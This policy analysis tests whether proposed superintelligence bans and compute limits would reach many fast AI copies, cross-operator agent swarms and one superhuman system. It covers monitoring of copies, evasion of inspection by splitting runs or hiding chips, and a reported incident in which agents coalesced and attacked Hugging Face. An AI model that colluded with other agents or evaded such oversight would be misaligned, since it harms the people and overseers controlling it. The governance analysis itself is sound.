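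Supervision also gets harder as the number of copies grows. At ten seconds each, reading the billion decisions that Anthropic's monitor checked in August would take one person more than 300 years without sleep. The company relies on automatic monitors for this reason, so the supervisors of human-level copies are mostly other copies.

A third group would draw the line at minds that no human can follow. An expert with enough time can check the work of a human-level system and find its mistakes, whether the system runs fast or in a million copies. With a quality superintelligence, the expert might not be able to tell why a plan would work, let alone whether it had a hidden purpose. In a related warning, Anthropic says that AI's growing role in building AI could make the resulting systems harder to understand or control. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute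 adds that the more of this work AI does, the more each generation of systems shapes the next.

The distinction is real but less sharp in practice. People can sometimes follow a result that none of them had found, as Bloom's reworking of Astra's proof shows. A supervisor who could understand any one of a billion decisions would still not have time to check most of them, and the errors missed that way can do as much damage as errors nobody could understand.

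### What each position implies for a ban

The three test cases show where these positions differ. The table lists what each view implies for the law, which in most cases its supporters have not spelled out.

| Position | Case A: a million fast, separate copies | Case B: 10,000 agents, several operators | Case C: one system beyond any human team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers are dangerous (Karnofsky) | Forbid | Forbid if the agents could copy themselves | Forbid |
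| All three forms are dangerous (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| Bounded services are safe (Drexler) | Permit if each copy has a limited task | Permit if people direct the project | Permit if it only answers set questions |
| Supervised systems are safe (Ball and others) | Permit with monitoring | Forbid unless somebody supervises the whole | Forbid if nobody can supervise it |
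| Only minds beyond human understanding are dangerous | Permit | Permit | Forbid |

Every position except Drexler's would forbid Case C or come close to doing so, and his exception depends on people being able to confine such a system to one question. The main dispute is over Case A, because it is the most useful of the three. A million copies of a skilled professional could do a great deal of ordinary work, and the companies that could run them have a strong interest in keeping them legal.

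If a ban covered only quality superintelligence, the permitted copies could lawfully do research until they produced the forbidden system, unless the law also restricted what AI research they may do or how much hardware they may use for it. That restriction would have to apply to systems that are not superintelligent, including some already in use in 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares's position avoids this problem by stopping the research itself, but it also gives up many systems that might have been safe.

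For those who rely on supervision, the number of copies matters less than whether people can follow what the copies are doing. A company running 1,000 agents without a working monitor would be in breach, while one running 30,000 with good monitoring might not be. Regulators would need access to the company's records and the skill to judge them. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic suggest that outsiders can do this when a company invites them in, but the redactions suggest that the public might still have to trust the outsiders' conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

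## Which forms do the proposed bans cover as written?

Whether case A would be legal under a particular ban depends mainly on what the law compares an AI system with, and on whether many copies can count as one system. Since 2025, most drafters have compared AI with human ability, while others have defined superintelligence by what it could do, such as overthrow a government. They have written very little about how to count copies.

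### Comparisons with human ability

The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

"All humans" could mean each person individually or humanity working together. Case A does not qualify under either reading. No copy is better than the best person in its field, and the million copies together do about as much thinking as 20 million people working round the clock, roughly a quarter of one per cent of the world's population. Case C would qualify only if it were better than people at nearly everything, so a system that settled famous conjectures but wrote mediocre contracts would not. The vagueness of "all humans" does little harm in a campaign statement, but it would be a problem in a law that copied the wording.

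A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It defines superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks" and is meant to halt progress before anyone builds a human-level general system that could automate AI research.

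One proposed agreement would cap the computation used in training, put AI chips under monitoring and forbid research that makes general AI more capable. Its inspectors would not have to judge how intelligent a system is. Self-driving cars and other systems built for one application would stay legal, and people could keep using existing models.

This deals with building models more than with running them. A company that had already trained a human-level model could run the million copies in case A, as long as it used a monitored data centre. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could do much of the work of AI development, governments would have to control inference as well, and that such controls would be more invasive.

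The research ban would presumably apply to whatever the AI copies worked on, but its enforcement relies partly on skilled people being scarce. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the forbidden research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. A million copies with the same skills would end that scarcity, and governments could not rely on them to report their operator.

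### Two versions of the American ban

The definition of superintelligence in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act changed in the three weeks between the bill's announcement and its unveiling. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar that accompanied the announcement on 3 September 2026, gives the first version. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces the second, from the sponsors' release of 23 September. Under both, a system is superintelligent if it meets either a test that compares it with people or a test of what it could do to them.

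| | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Matches or exceeds human performance | Exceeds human performance |
| Breadth | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains |
| Potential | Includes systems that somebody could easily modify to qualify | Not mentioned |
| Alternative test | AI systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | An AI able to destroy or disempower humanity |

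Both are the sponsors' summaries, and a court would apply the bill's fuller wording. Still, the differences are large enough to change the result for case A.

The first version would ban any human-level system, meaning one that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, even if it ran as a single copy at ordinary speed. This covers all three forms of superintelligence, since each is well above human level. The ban might also cover products already on sale, because the summary does not specify which humans it means, and by 2026 leading models could match an average person at a great many tasks.

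The second version is narrower, and whether it covers case A depends on what "performance" means. Each copy exceeds any person if performance includes speed, but equals a professional if it means only the quality of the work.

The choice of human for the comparison matters just as much. A system as good as a professional in most fields is better than any single person across most domains, because nobody is a skilled lawyer, engineer, doctor and accountant at once. But it is not better than the best specialist in each field. The same question applies to the agents in case B, although they have no speed advantage. Case C qualifies if its superiority extends to most domains.

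Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Representative Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot but could delay the next generation.

### Tests with several conditions

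An earlier American bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, adds conditions to the human comparison but would not ban anything. The Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. According to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), it would set up a secure federal testing programme to give the government evidence for managing risks as AI approaches human level.

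LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes the systems the bill's programme must assess as able to operate by themselves for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. A single copy from case A could meet all three conditions if it were able to rewrite its own code or train a replacement. Running a million copies would not change whether it met them.

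The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a similar combination in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He is most concerned about systems with high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he favours tools that lack at least one of the three. A program that predicts protein shapes might be more capable than any chemist, but it isn't general. A broad question-answering system isn't autonomous if it stops after each answer.

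Aguirre's test would cover the human-level agents in cases A and B if a professional's ability counts as "high". It might permit case C, the most capable of the three, if that system only answered people's questions, a result Drexler would accept. However, autonomy is often the easiest of the three properties to add. An operator can put a question-answering model in a harness that feeds each answer back as the next question, without further training. A test of the system's current behavior alone would miss this possibility, but the "easily modified" wording of 3 September would cover it.

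### Defining superintelligence by its power over the state

ControlAI drafted Clause 3 of the British bill to cover any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The clause makes no comparison with human intelligence.

This definition has an advantage over those above because it can cover a system whether its power comes from speed, numbers or cleverness. An inspector would not have to measure any of these, but would need to know whether the authorities could still do their jobs if the system worked against them.

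The clause can also cover systems that nobody would call superintelligent. Clause 2 defines an AI system as any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. A fleet of self-guiding drones designed to defeat British forces would seem to meet both clauses, although each drone might be no more intelligent than a dog. The prohibition also binds the Crown, so it would apply to the government's own projects.

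Whether a system is legal also depends on the country's defences. A system that could disable the police's computers in 2027 might be unable to do so in 2028, after the police had repaired them. A developer therefore can't determine legality by testing the system alone.

For case A, much depends on whether a court considers each copy separately or all the copies together. One copy has the abilities of a capable professional, and no single professional could neutralise the police. A million copies might be able to, for the reasons Karnofsky gives. But the copies in case A don't communicate, so a court would also have to decide whether clause 3 covers what they could do if somebody connected them.

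Case C is covered only if it can work out how to defeat an army or a police force. A system limited to mathematics would remain legal, however far it surpassed human mathematicians.

The American bill's alternative test is similar but harder to meet. A system would have to be able to destroy or disempower humanity, and the summary gives overthrowing the federal government as an example. An AI that could defeat a city's police force would not meet this test, though a comparable threat to British policing might satisfy clause 3.

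### Does "AI system" include a swarm?

Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, has publicly described superintelligence as "swarms" of systems. That is close to Bostrom's collective form, but neither clause 2 nor clause 3 of ControlAI's bill mentions swarms or several systems acting together.

The clauses could reasonably be read to cover them anyway. Engineers routinely call a group of cooperating programs a system, and clause 2 does not require a single model, machine or operator. In British law, singular words in an Act also generally include the plural unless the Act shows a contrary intention, so clause 3 could apply to several AI systems that together have the necessary capabilities.

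There are three difficulties:

- Clause 2 refers to what a system's developers specified in advance. A swarm that forms by itself, as the July 2026 group did, has no developers of its own, only the developers of its members.
- Courts tend to read criminal offences narrowly when the wording is doubtful. The maximum sentence here is life imprisonment.
- The offence of operating a superintelligence in clause 9 requires intention. An operator with ten agents in case B may know nothing about the other 9,990.

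The third problem is the hardest to overcome, because it would remain even if a court accepted that the whole swarm was one system. As worded, the bill probably covers a swarm that one company runs deliberately, but probably not one that forms among several companies' agents.

Clause 38 weakens it further by requiring that a substantial part of the steps take place in the United Kingdom, or that somebody direct or cause such work there. If most of the agents in case B ran on foreign servers for foreign companies, a court might be able to try only the British operators of the rest, whose own share would look harmless.

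ControlAI did consider capabilities that build up across systems. Clause 35 requires the government to report to Parliament each year on the "emergence, aggregation or coalescence" of capabilities that might become dangerous, but it creates no offence.

The American summaries raise the same issue. The alternative test of 3 September refers to "AI systems" in the plural, which fits a group, while the version of 23 September refers to "an AI". The change may matter little in court, because federal law has a similar rule about singular and plural. It is still surprising, because the bill's sponsors cited the July incident as a reason for acting, and the group of agents involved alarmed them without any one agent having to be superhuman. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quoted one agent's message, "We should obey collective", in its September release and complained that OpenAI took nearly two weeks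 to discover what was happening.

### The three cases compared

The table applies each definition to the test cases. It leaves out the separate rules on research and dangerous skills, which reach further.

| Definition | Basis | Case A: a million fast, separate copies | Case B: 10,000 agents, several operators | Case C: one system beyond any human team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute statement | Better than all humans at nearly all tasks | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if better at nearly everything |
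| Scher and colleagues | Much smarter than humans at all tasks | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if better at everything |
| American ban, 3 September | Matches human performance in a broad range of tasks | Covered: one copy is enough | Covered: one agent is enough | Covered if its ability is broad |
| American ban, 23 September | Exceeds human performance in most domains | Depends on whether speed counts and which human is meant | Depends on which human is meant | Covered if its ability is broad |
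| American ban, alternative test | Could destroy or disempower humanity | Only if the copies count together | Only if the agents count together and are powerful enough | Covered if it has that power |
| Risk Evaluation Act (testing only) | Matches humans, works alone, could modify itself | Covered if a copy could modify itself | Covered if an agent could modify itself | Covered only if it also works alone and could modify itself |
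| Aguirre's test | High autonomy, generality and intelligence | Covered if human level counts as high | Covered if human level counts as high | Not covered if it only answers questions |
| British bill, clause 3 | Could override the state's authorities | Only if the copies count together | Only if the agents count together and are powerful enough | Covered if it has that power |

Only the wording of 3 September covers cases A and B without further argument, because it treats each member as illegal. No definition refers to the number of copies, and speed matters only if a court interprets "performance" to include it. The definitions cover the collective form least well. If no agent in a group matches a professional, as in the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues describe, the comparisons with humans would not cover the group unless a court treated it as one system.

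### What the bills forbid below the ceiling

Both bans also restrict systems and activities that fall short of superintelligence, including some of the AI research that could lead to it.

The British bill makes it an offence to pursue automated AI research, with the same penalties as building a superintelligence. For a company, these include a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The offence covers AI systems that act with "material autonomy". This means that the system determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research without a person having specified or approved them before each material stage.

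This would affect work that companies were already doing in 2026, such as the research that Claude "led" at Anthropic under a person's supervision. The work would remain legal if somebody approved the design before each stage, but it could be a crime if the supervisor only watched or checked the result afterwards. A company could comply by adding approvals, though this would slow the research.

The offence also removes the need to count agents together when they are designing a new AI model. If the agents in case B were doing this, each operator would commit the offence through its own share of the research, so a prosecutor would not need to prove that the 10,000 agents form one system. A prosecutor could not use the offence this way if the agents were designing a drug or planning a takeover of the electricity market.

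The draft has errors that need correcting before a court could use it. The definition of material autonomy refers to itself instead of the list of research activities above it, and two of the penalty clauses cite subsections that do not match the offences. A committee could easily correct these.

A second set of rules covers four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A system counts as having a skill if it can use it without meaningful human direction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face clearly had the skill of breaking into computer systems.

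Ministers would have to prescribe precautions that stop developers from materially improving these skills and that address other abilities likely to strengthen them. The ability to cooperate with other agents could be one, since it helped the July group mount its attack. Ministers could therefore restrict the training of agents to work in teams, even though the bill never mentions swarms.

The clause on computing power, the third subject, would require designated providers to record who uses their capacity, how much and for what, and to report large users to the government. It sets no maximum. A company running case A would appear in these reports, but the few chips needed for case B, split among several operators, almost certainly would not.

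The American bill has a comparable list. Roll Call reports that it would ban systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify their own functions. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human input.

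Taken literally, this list would undo most of the narrowing between the two versions. A human-level system can almost certainly deceive somebody, because professionals can, and it can probably write its successor's code. One copy from case A would then be illegal as a precursor, even though it only matches human performance and the main definition requires a system to exceed it. That depends on how much deception or self-modification the bill requires, which the sponsors' descriptions do not specify.

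### Objections to the definitions

One objection to defining superintelligence by comparison with humans is that the resulting bans forbid too much. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors of the American bill for taking the danger seriously but did not endorse the ban, and called for "a more measured approach". The sponsors have partly answered this objection by changing "match" to "exceed", but it can still be raised against the list of precursor characteristics.

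The other objection is that the ceiling applies too late. If a law forbids only systems that already exceed people in most domains, the first proof of a violation may be a working superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, so governments should set conservative limits and intervene before training. Sanders and Casar's proposal would address this by pausing advanced AI and requiring companies to submit their plans to a new department before they begin development. Tom's Guide reports that the department could also order a dangerous system to be disconnected, modified or disabled.

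The same problem is harder for tests based on outcomes, because nobody can safely let a system try to overthrow a government. To get around this, ControlAI's draft would let inspectors test a system themselves and forbid the developer from observing or recording the test, so that the company can't train its next model to pass.

Prosecutors also wouldn't always have to prove that a superintelligence exists. A person commits an offence by recklessly disregarding the risk of developing one, and the court presumes a substantial risk if the person's work has materially improved one of the four precursor skills. Many cases would therefore depend on whether a model had become better at hacking or manipulation, which existing tests can at least partly measure. The drawback is that most prosecutions would rely on a list of skills that a model could have at far below human level, rather than on the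 neutral definition in clause 3.

That list also gives ministers a great deal of power, since they can add skills and write the precautions. Under the draft, Parliament must approve any added skill. Before prescribing precautions, the minister must publish the threats they address and the evidence that they go no further than necessary, and must review that assessment at least every six months. A developer who discovers an accidental breach could report it with some protection from prosecution. These safeguards are useful, but a company still cannot be sure what will be illegal a year later.

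A ban on research avoids the need to judge systems, but it restricts scientists directly. Scher and colleagues concede that this is "controversial and normally a bad idea". But they argue that AI improves through both more computation and better algorithms, so limiting only one lets progress continue through the other.

Another objection is that tracking researchers and chips could help an authoritarian government. Proponents of a ban reply that the present course is riskier, because an aligned superintelligence might give between one and ten people power over everyone else. This reply is strongest if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, governments would be accepting the surveillance long before they saw the benefit.

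Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, also reject a compulsory American pause unless other countries join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Both bills therefore direct their governments to seek an international agreement. Sanders compares the task with Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Cappelletti. If a swarm's operators were in different countries, a ban would need such an agreement to cover it, since no single country could regulate all of them.

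### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals was law in autumn 2026. The House of Commons listed the British bill's second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November 2026. It is a private member's bill, so it can be debated on only a small number of Fridays, which it shares with other such bills, and ministers had already declined to support it. If it passed, it would take effect three months after royal assent, although the rules on precursor skills would also need regulations from the Home Secretary.

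The sponsors of the American ban announced it before releasing its full text. On 3 September, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear how much support the bill would attract, partly for this reason. The bill still had no number when the sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, and Tom's Guide has since reported that it remains in committee. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Casar wanted Democrats to make it a priority if they won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections.

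Hawley's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, and LegisLetter records no floor debate since. No government backs the agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. The institute accepts that the political will does not yet exist and suggests starting with smaller steps, such as transparency measures between countries.

The American government has given "superintelligence" a different meaning. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that official documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams concluded from his remarks that he did not know the term already had a specific meaning. A week later, he and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under that usage, the accord's title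 refers to AI of every kind, including ordinary spam filters, and so sets no limit on capability. An American statute that used the word without defining it could now be read with either meaning.

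## Which forms do limits on computing power stop?

An inspector can count chips and arithmetic operations without deciding whether a system is superintelligent, so several proposals put their ceilings on computing power. They limit four different things:

- **Training FLOP**, the total computation that goes into making a model. A cap here restrains quality, because larger training runs have generally produced better models.
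- **Further training**, the computation anyone may spend on improving a model that already exists. This also restrains quality, and it could hold back collectives if agents need special training to cooperate.
- **FLOP/s**, the rate at which a facility or an AI system may compute. This restrains speed and numbers jointly, because an operator can trade one for the other.
- **Hardware**, meaning the chips people may own or the data centres they may build. This restrains the total number of copies, but only if the rule also covers chips that are already running.

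None of these limits measures what a system can do, so a model that became highly intelligent through a better training method, using little computing power, would comply with all of them.

### The numbers in the proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international agreements on AI. Four of them set numerical limits: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre's plan in *How to not build AGI* (from Keep the Future Human), *A Narrow Path* (a 2025 plan by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, and others), and the global "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025).

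| Limit | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | *A Narrow Path* | Keep the Future Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Ban on further training above | none | 10^23 FLOP | none | none |
| Ban on computing faster than | none | none | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Licence, report or monitoring for training above | none | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
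| Licence, report or monitoring for hardware above | none | 16 H100s | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The original documents support most of these figures. Scher and colleagues' treaty contains all four figures attributed to it. It counts fine-tuning as training, so its monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP covers existing models as well as new ones. A ControlAI briefing for governments gives the same licence thresholds as *A Narrow Path*.

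The figure for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less certain. In discussing thresholds, they mention 10^25 FLOP only as a number that regulatory proposals often cite and that would trigger closer scrutiny, not a ban. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the later one may give the figure intended in the earlier one.

*A Narrow Path* limits the computing power of a facility, while Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to the rate of computation behind an AI system's outputs, wherever the chips are. His limit of 10^27 FLOP covers all the computation that went into an output, including both training and running the model.

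The bans on training differ by a factor of a thousand, mainly because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need. In a post about its thresholds, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes its 10^24 FLOP limit as a gamble that this is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins. The limit is low by current standards. A run of that size costs around a million dollars, and DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open models from 2025, each used four or five times as much computation. According to a commenter on the post, the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, and a Californian law sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26.

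The institute wanted a margin because the computation needed for a given ability has fallen about threefold a year, and perhaps faster recently. If that continued for two years, a 10^24 FLOP run would produce a model that now takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Another commenter thinks 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 could complete a run of that size in a little over a day, and no inspector could police runs that small.

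### Why existing models stay legal

Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Answering a question leaves the parameters unchanged, so the ban doesn't cover running a model, even one whose training before the treaty used a hundred times the permitted amount of computation.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Governments can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, but they can still stop people from making large changes to it, which is the purpose of the lower limit on further training.

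The amount of work this leaves legal is very large. Under the one-chip assumptions used earlier (10^11 FLOP per token, ten tokens per second at human pace, and 10% of a chip's capacity usable), a model using 10^24 FLOP for inference would produce 10^13 tokens. That is 10^12 seconds of thinking at human pace, or about 140,000 working years of 2,000 hours. With 10^27 FLOP, it would be about 140 million working years.

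The million fast copies in case A would use 10^24 FLOP every 14 hours. In a year, they could do more than 600 times the computation of the forbidden training run without breaking the training limit.

Scher and colleagues suggest enforcing a training ban with slow cables between chips. These would allow inference but not training, because with the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than inference does. The cables would barely affect Case A's copies, which never communicate. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that such limits will stop even training for long. They cite Google DeepMind researchers who in 2025 trained models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth and achieved comparable results.

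The limit on further training is harder to judge. Reinforcement learning after the initial training has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning, so a strict cap could prevent real gains in quality. But as worded, the treaty's limit applies to each run, and runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, so a developer might divide one large improvement into many small ones. Scher and colleagues calculate that a run of 10^22 FLOP would take about a week on 16 H100s, so ten runs would take about ten weeks.

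Aguirre's method of counting computation, set out in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, would make this kind of splitting pointless. It adds the computation used for fine-tuning to the computation that produced the original model. If a large model generates training data for a small one, the small model's total also includes the computation used to train the large model.

### What limits on hardware allow

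A limit on FLOP/s does affect models that already exist, because it restricts how much computation anyone can run per second. The next table applies the relation between the number of copies and their speed to the proposed limits.

| Limit | H100s | Copies at human pace | Copies at 20 times human pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 1,600 | 80 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
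| 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 1 million | 50,000 |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 10 million | 500,000 |

These figures are also calculated from assumptions, and the earlier range of six to 720 copies per chip applies to every row. Sixteen H100s might run between about 100 and 11,500 copies.

Memory limits could lower the figure further. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 GB. A model with a trillion stored parameters, at one byte each, would leave 280 GB for the copies' records. That is enough for 700 copies at the 0.4 GB per copy in the one-chip example, or about 70 if each copy keeps a record ten times as long. Still, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and even 70 copies doing professional work without rest would be a good return.

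The FLOP/s limits seem to be meant to slow training. A facility at the 10^19 limit in *A Narrow Path* would need just over three years at full speed to reach the plan's 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues say they set their limit at 16 H100s to make an illegal training run impractically slow, since reaching 10^24 FLOP on that hardware would take two years. A limit that slows training can still permit a very large AI workforce.

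Limits on total FLOP/s do little to stop a system that is superintelligent only because it is fast. One copy running at 10,000 times human speed, the speed of Bostrom's emulation, would need about 100 H100s, the same computing power as 10,000 copies at human speed. Today's chips can't run a large model that fast, but that is an engineering obstacle, and none of the bans on FLOP/s would stop somebody who overcame it. The proposal that deals with speed directly is Aguirre's, which suggests that chips could block a model from running above a set inference speed.

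The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Sanders introduced on 25 March, takes the hardware approach but sets no limit on computation. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on product safety, jobs, electricity bills and the environment, and expressly ended the moratorium. It covers sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it doesn't define, and sites with a peak load above 20 megawatts that have either the dense power supply or the liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

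By Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so a 20-megawatt site could hold about 20,000 H100s and run two million copies at human pace. Existing sites could continue to run anything. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would be enough for case A eight times over.

The moratorium would still slow the growth of all three forms, because AI companies need more chips for both training and inference. It would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for companies to build abroad instead. Its quarterly public reports would cover each site's energy, water, noise and wages, but not its chips. An inspector could estimate the number of chips from the energy figures, but could not tell from the reports what the chips run.

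### Using more computation to answer

A model's training determines less of what it can do than it used to, which weakens the idea behind training limits. Developers can now get better results from the same model by using more computing power on each answer. The model can reason for longer, make many attempts and keep the best, or divide the work among agents.

The tests of 2025 and 2026 described earlier suggest that this works within limits. Token use explained most of the variation in results on Anthropic's research tests, and GPT-6 Astra solved three of its Erdős conjectures only with a larger budget.

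But GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of those conjectures, even with nearly twice as many tokens as Astra. Extra inference narrows the gap between two models when the weaker one can sometimes succeed, but does little when the weaker one almost never succeeds.

As a rough calculation, suppose a model that complies with the training limit solves a certain problem once in a thousand attempts, and a reliable checker can recognise the answer. Each attempt takes 10 million tokens and uses 10^18 FLOP. About 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of success and use 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a third of the amount at which Scher and colleagues would start to monitor a training run. A developer that needed ten times the permitted training to get a reliable model might get the same answer this way without applying for permission.

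A better harness can improve a system without training, so it may avoid the limits too. Scher and colleagues propose a list of approved training methods, but their definition leaves out methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. However, their commentary on the research ban includes better inference algorithms, so it is unclear whether the treaty would restrict a better harness.

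### How the proposals deal with inference

Scher and colleagues rely mainly on getting the treaty in place before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, because checking what a model does is harder than checking whether somebody is training a new one. In August 2025, they judged that existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through inference.

That judgement looked weaker a year later, when Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. The leading models had moved much closer to the point at which Scher and colleagues themselves say governments would have to control inference as well.

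Under the treaty, inspectors could restrict how fast chips compute, or order operators to switch them off if nobody could tell permitted work from forbidden work. The United States and China, which would lead the treaty's council, could also cap the number of AI chips manufacturers produce each year. A production cap would eventually restrain every form of superintelligence, but would not affect chips already installed.

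Besides limiting the rate of inference, Aguirre proposes that chips run on a metered licence. Operators would have to request more computation at regular intervals, and a regulator could turn a model off by refusing. Clusters of more than 10^18 FLOP/s would need this permission. He concedes that a computing cap is "a somewhat blunt tool" and, unless it is quite low, probably wouldn't prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. For such systems he relies on strict legal liability and safety regulation.

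Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a similar licence that gives each chip a fixed budget of FLOP. Since a chip performs the same kind of arithmetic for training and inference, the budget could limit both. They think engineers could write a version for existing chips within a year, though a well-funded operator might tamper with it. They also describe model locking, in which chips encrypt a new model so that it runs only on approved hardware. That could stop a thief from running copies, but the developer could still run a million of its own.

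### The three cases under each limit

Case A needs about 200,000 H100s, or 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and case B needs about 100. The hardware case C needs depends on how the system works. If it used the model in the one-chip example, one copy at human pace would need a hundredth of an H100's arithmetic capacity.

| Limit | Case A: a million fast, separate copies | Case B: 10,000 agents, several operators | Case C: one system beyond any human team |
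|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Not stopped if the model exists | Not stopped if the models exist | Stopped only if its training exceeds the cap |
| Further training | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped only if it needs a large improvement to an existing model |
| 10^19 FLOP/s per facility | Stopped on one site, legal if split among 20 | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| 10^20 FLOP/s behind an output | Depends on how inspectors count | Not stopped | Not stopped unless it uses enormous computation |
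| 16 H100s | Monitored but allowed | Monitored on one site, perhaps not if split | Unmonitored if it fits |
| Data-centre moratorium | Not stopped on existing sites | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Whether case A exceeds Aguirre's limit depends on how its computation is counted. His definition includes only computation that could have affected the output in question. The copies in case A don't affect one another, so each counts separately, at about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, five million times below the limit. If the copies shared their results, inspectors would add their speeds together, but the total of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s would still be only a fifth of the limit. The appendix also includes a shortcut for a model that runs steadily, which is to use the cluster's total speed. Calculated from the chips' rated speed, that total is twice the limit.

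Aguirre's cap on total computation would affect a communicating version of case A more. Its copies would use 10^27 FLOP in about 19 months, even before inspectors added the computation used to train the model. The count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input, so the cap would most restrict a collective that worked for a long time without people.

In case B, the 100 chips become invisible once at least seven operators share them, because each could then hold 16 or fewer. Scher and colleagues' definition of a cluster might still cover the whole group, because it includes chips "networked to perform workloads together". Agents that pass messages to each other arguably fit that description, though they might exchange too little data for anyone to notice.

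The 16-chip threshold also limits memory, which could matter for case C. If the system had 5 trillion active parameters, a hundred times as many as in the one-chip example, running one copy at human pace would take only about one H100's processing power. But at one byte each, the parameters would need about 5 TB of memory, roughly four times what 16 H100s have. The operator would therefore need a monitored site, whereas an equally capable system that relied on a small model and long reasoning would not need one.

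The cases that need the least hardware are also the easiest to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find sites of 10,000 H100s or more by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that looked for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Case A would be hard to hide because it would draw about 200 megawatts. All the hardware for case B could fit in the container.

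Inspectors could also work from sales records. Of about 20 million leading AI chips worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Those chips probably belong to many owners, but one owner holding them all could run case A about five times over. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that if an owner tries to hide a site, nobody can rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. By the same arithmetic, facilities of that size could run 1 to 10 million copies at human pace.

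## How could a rule be drafted to reach all three forms?

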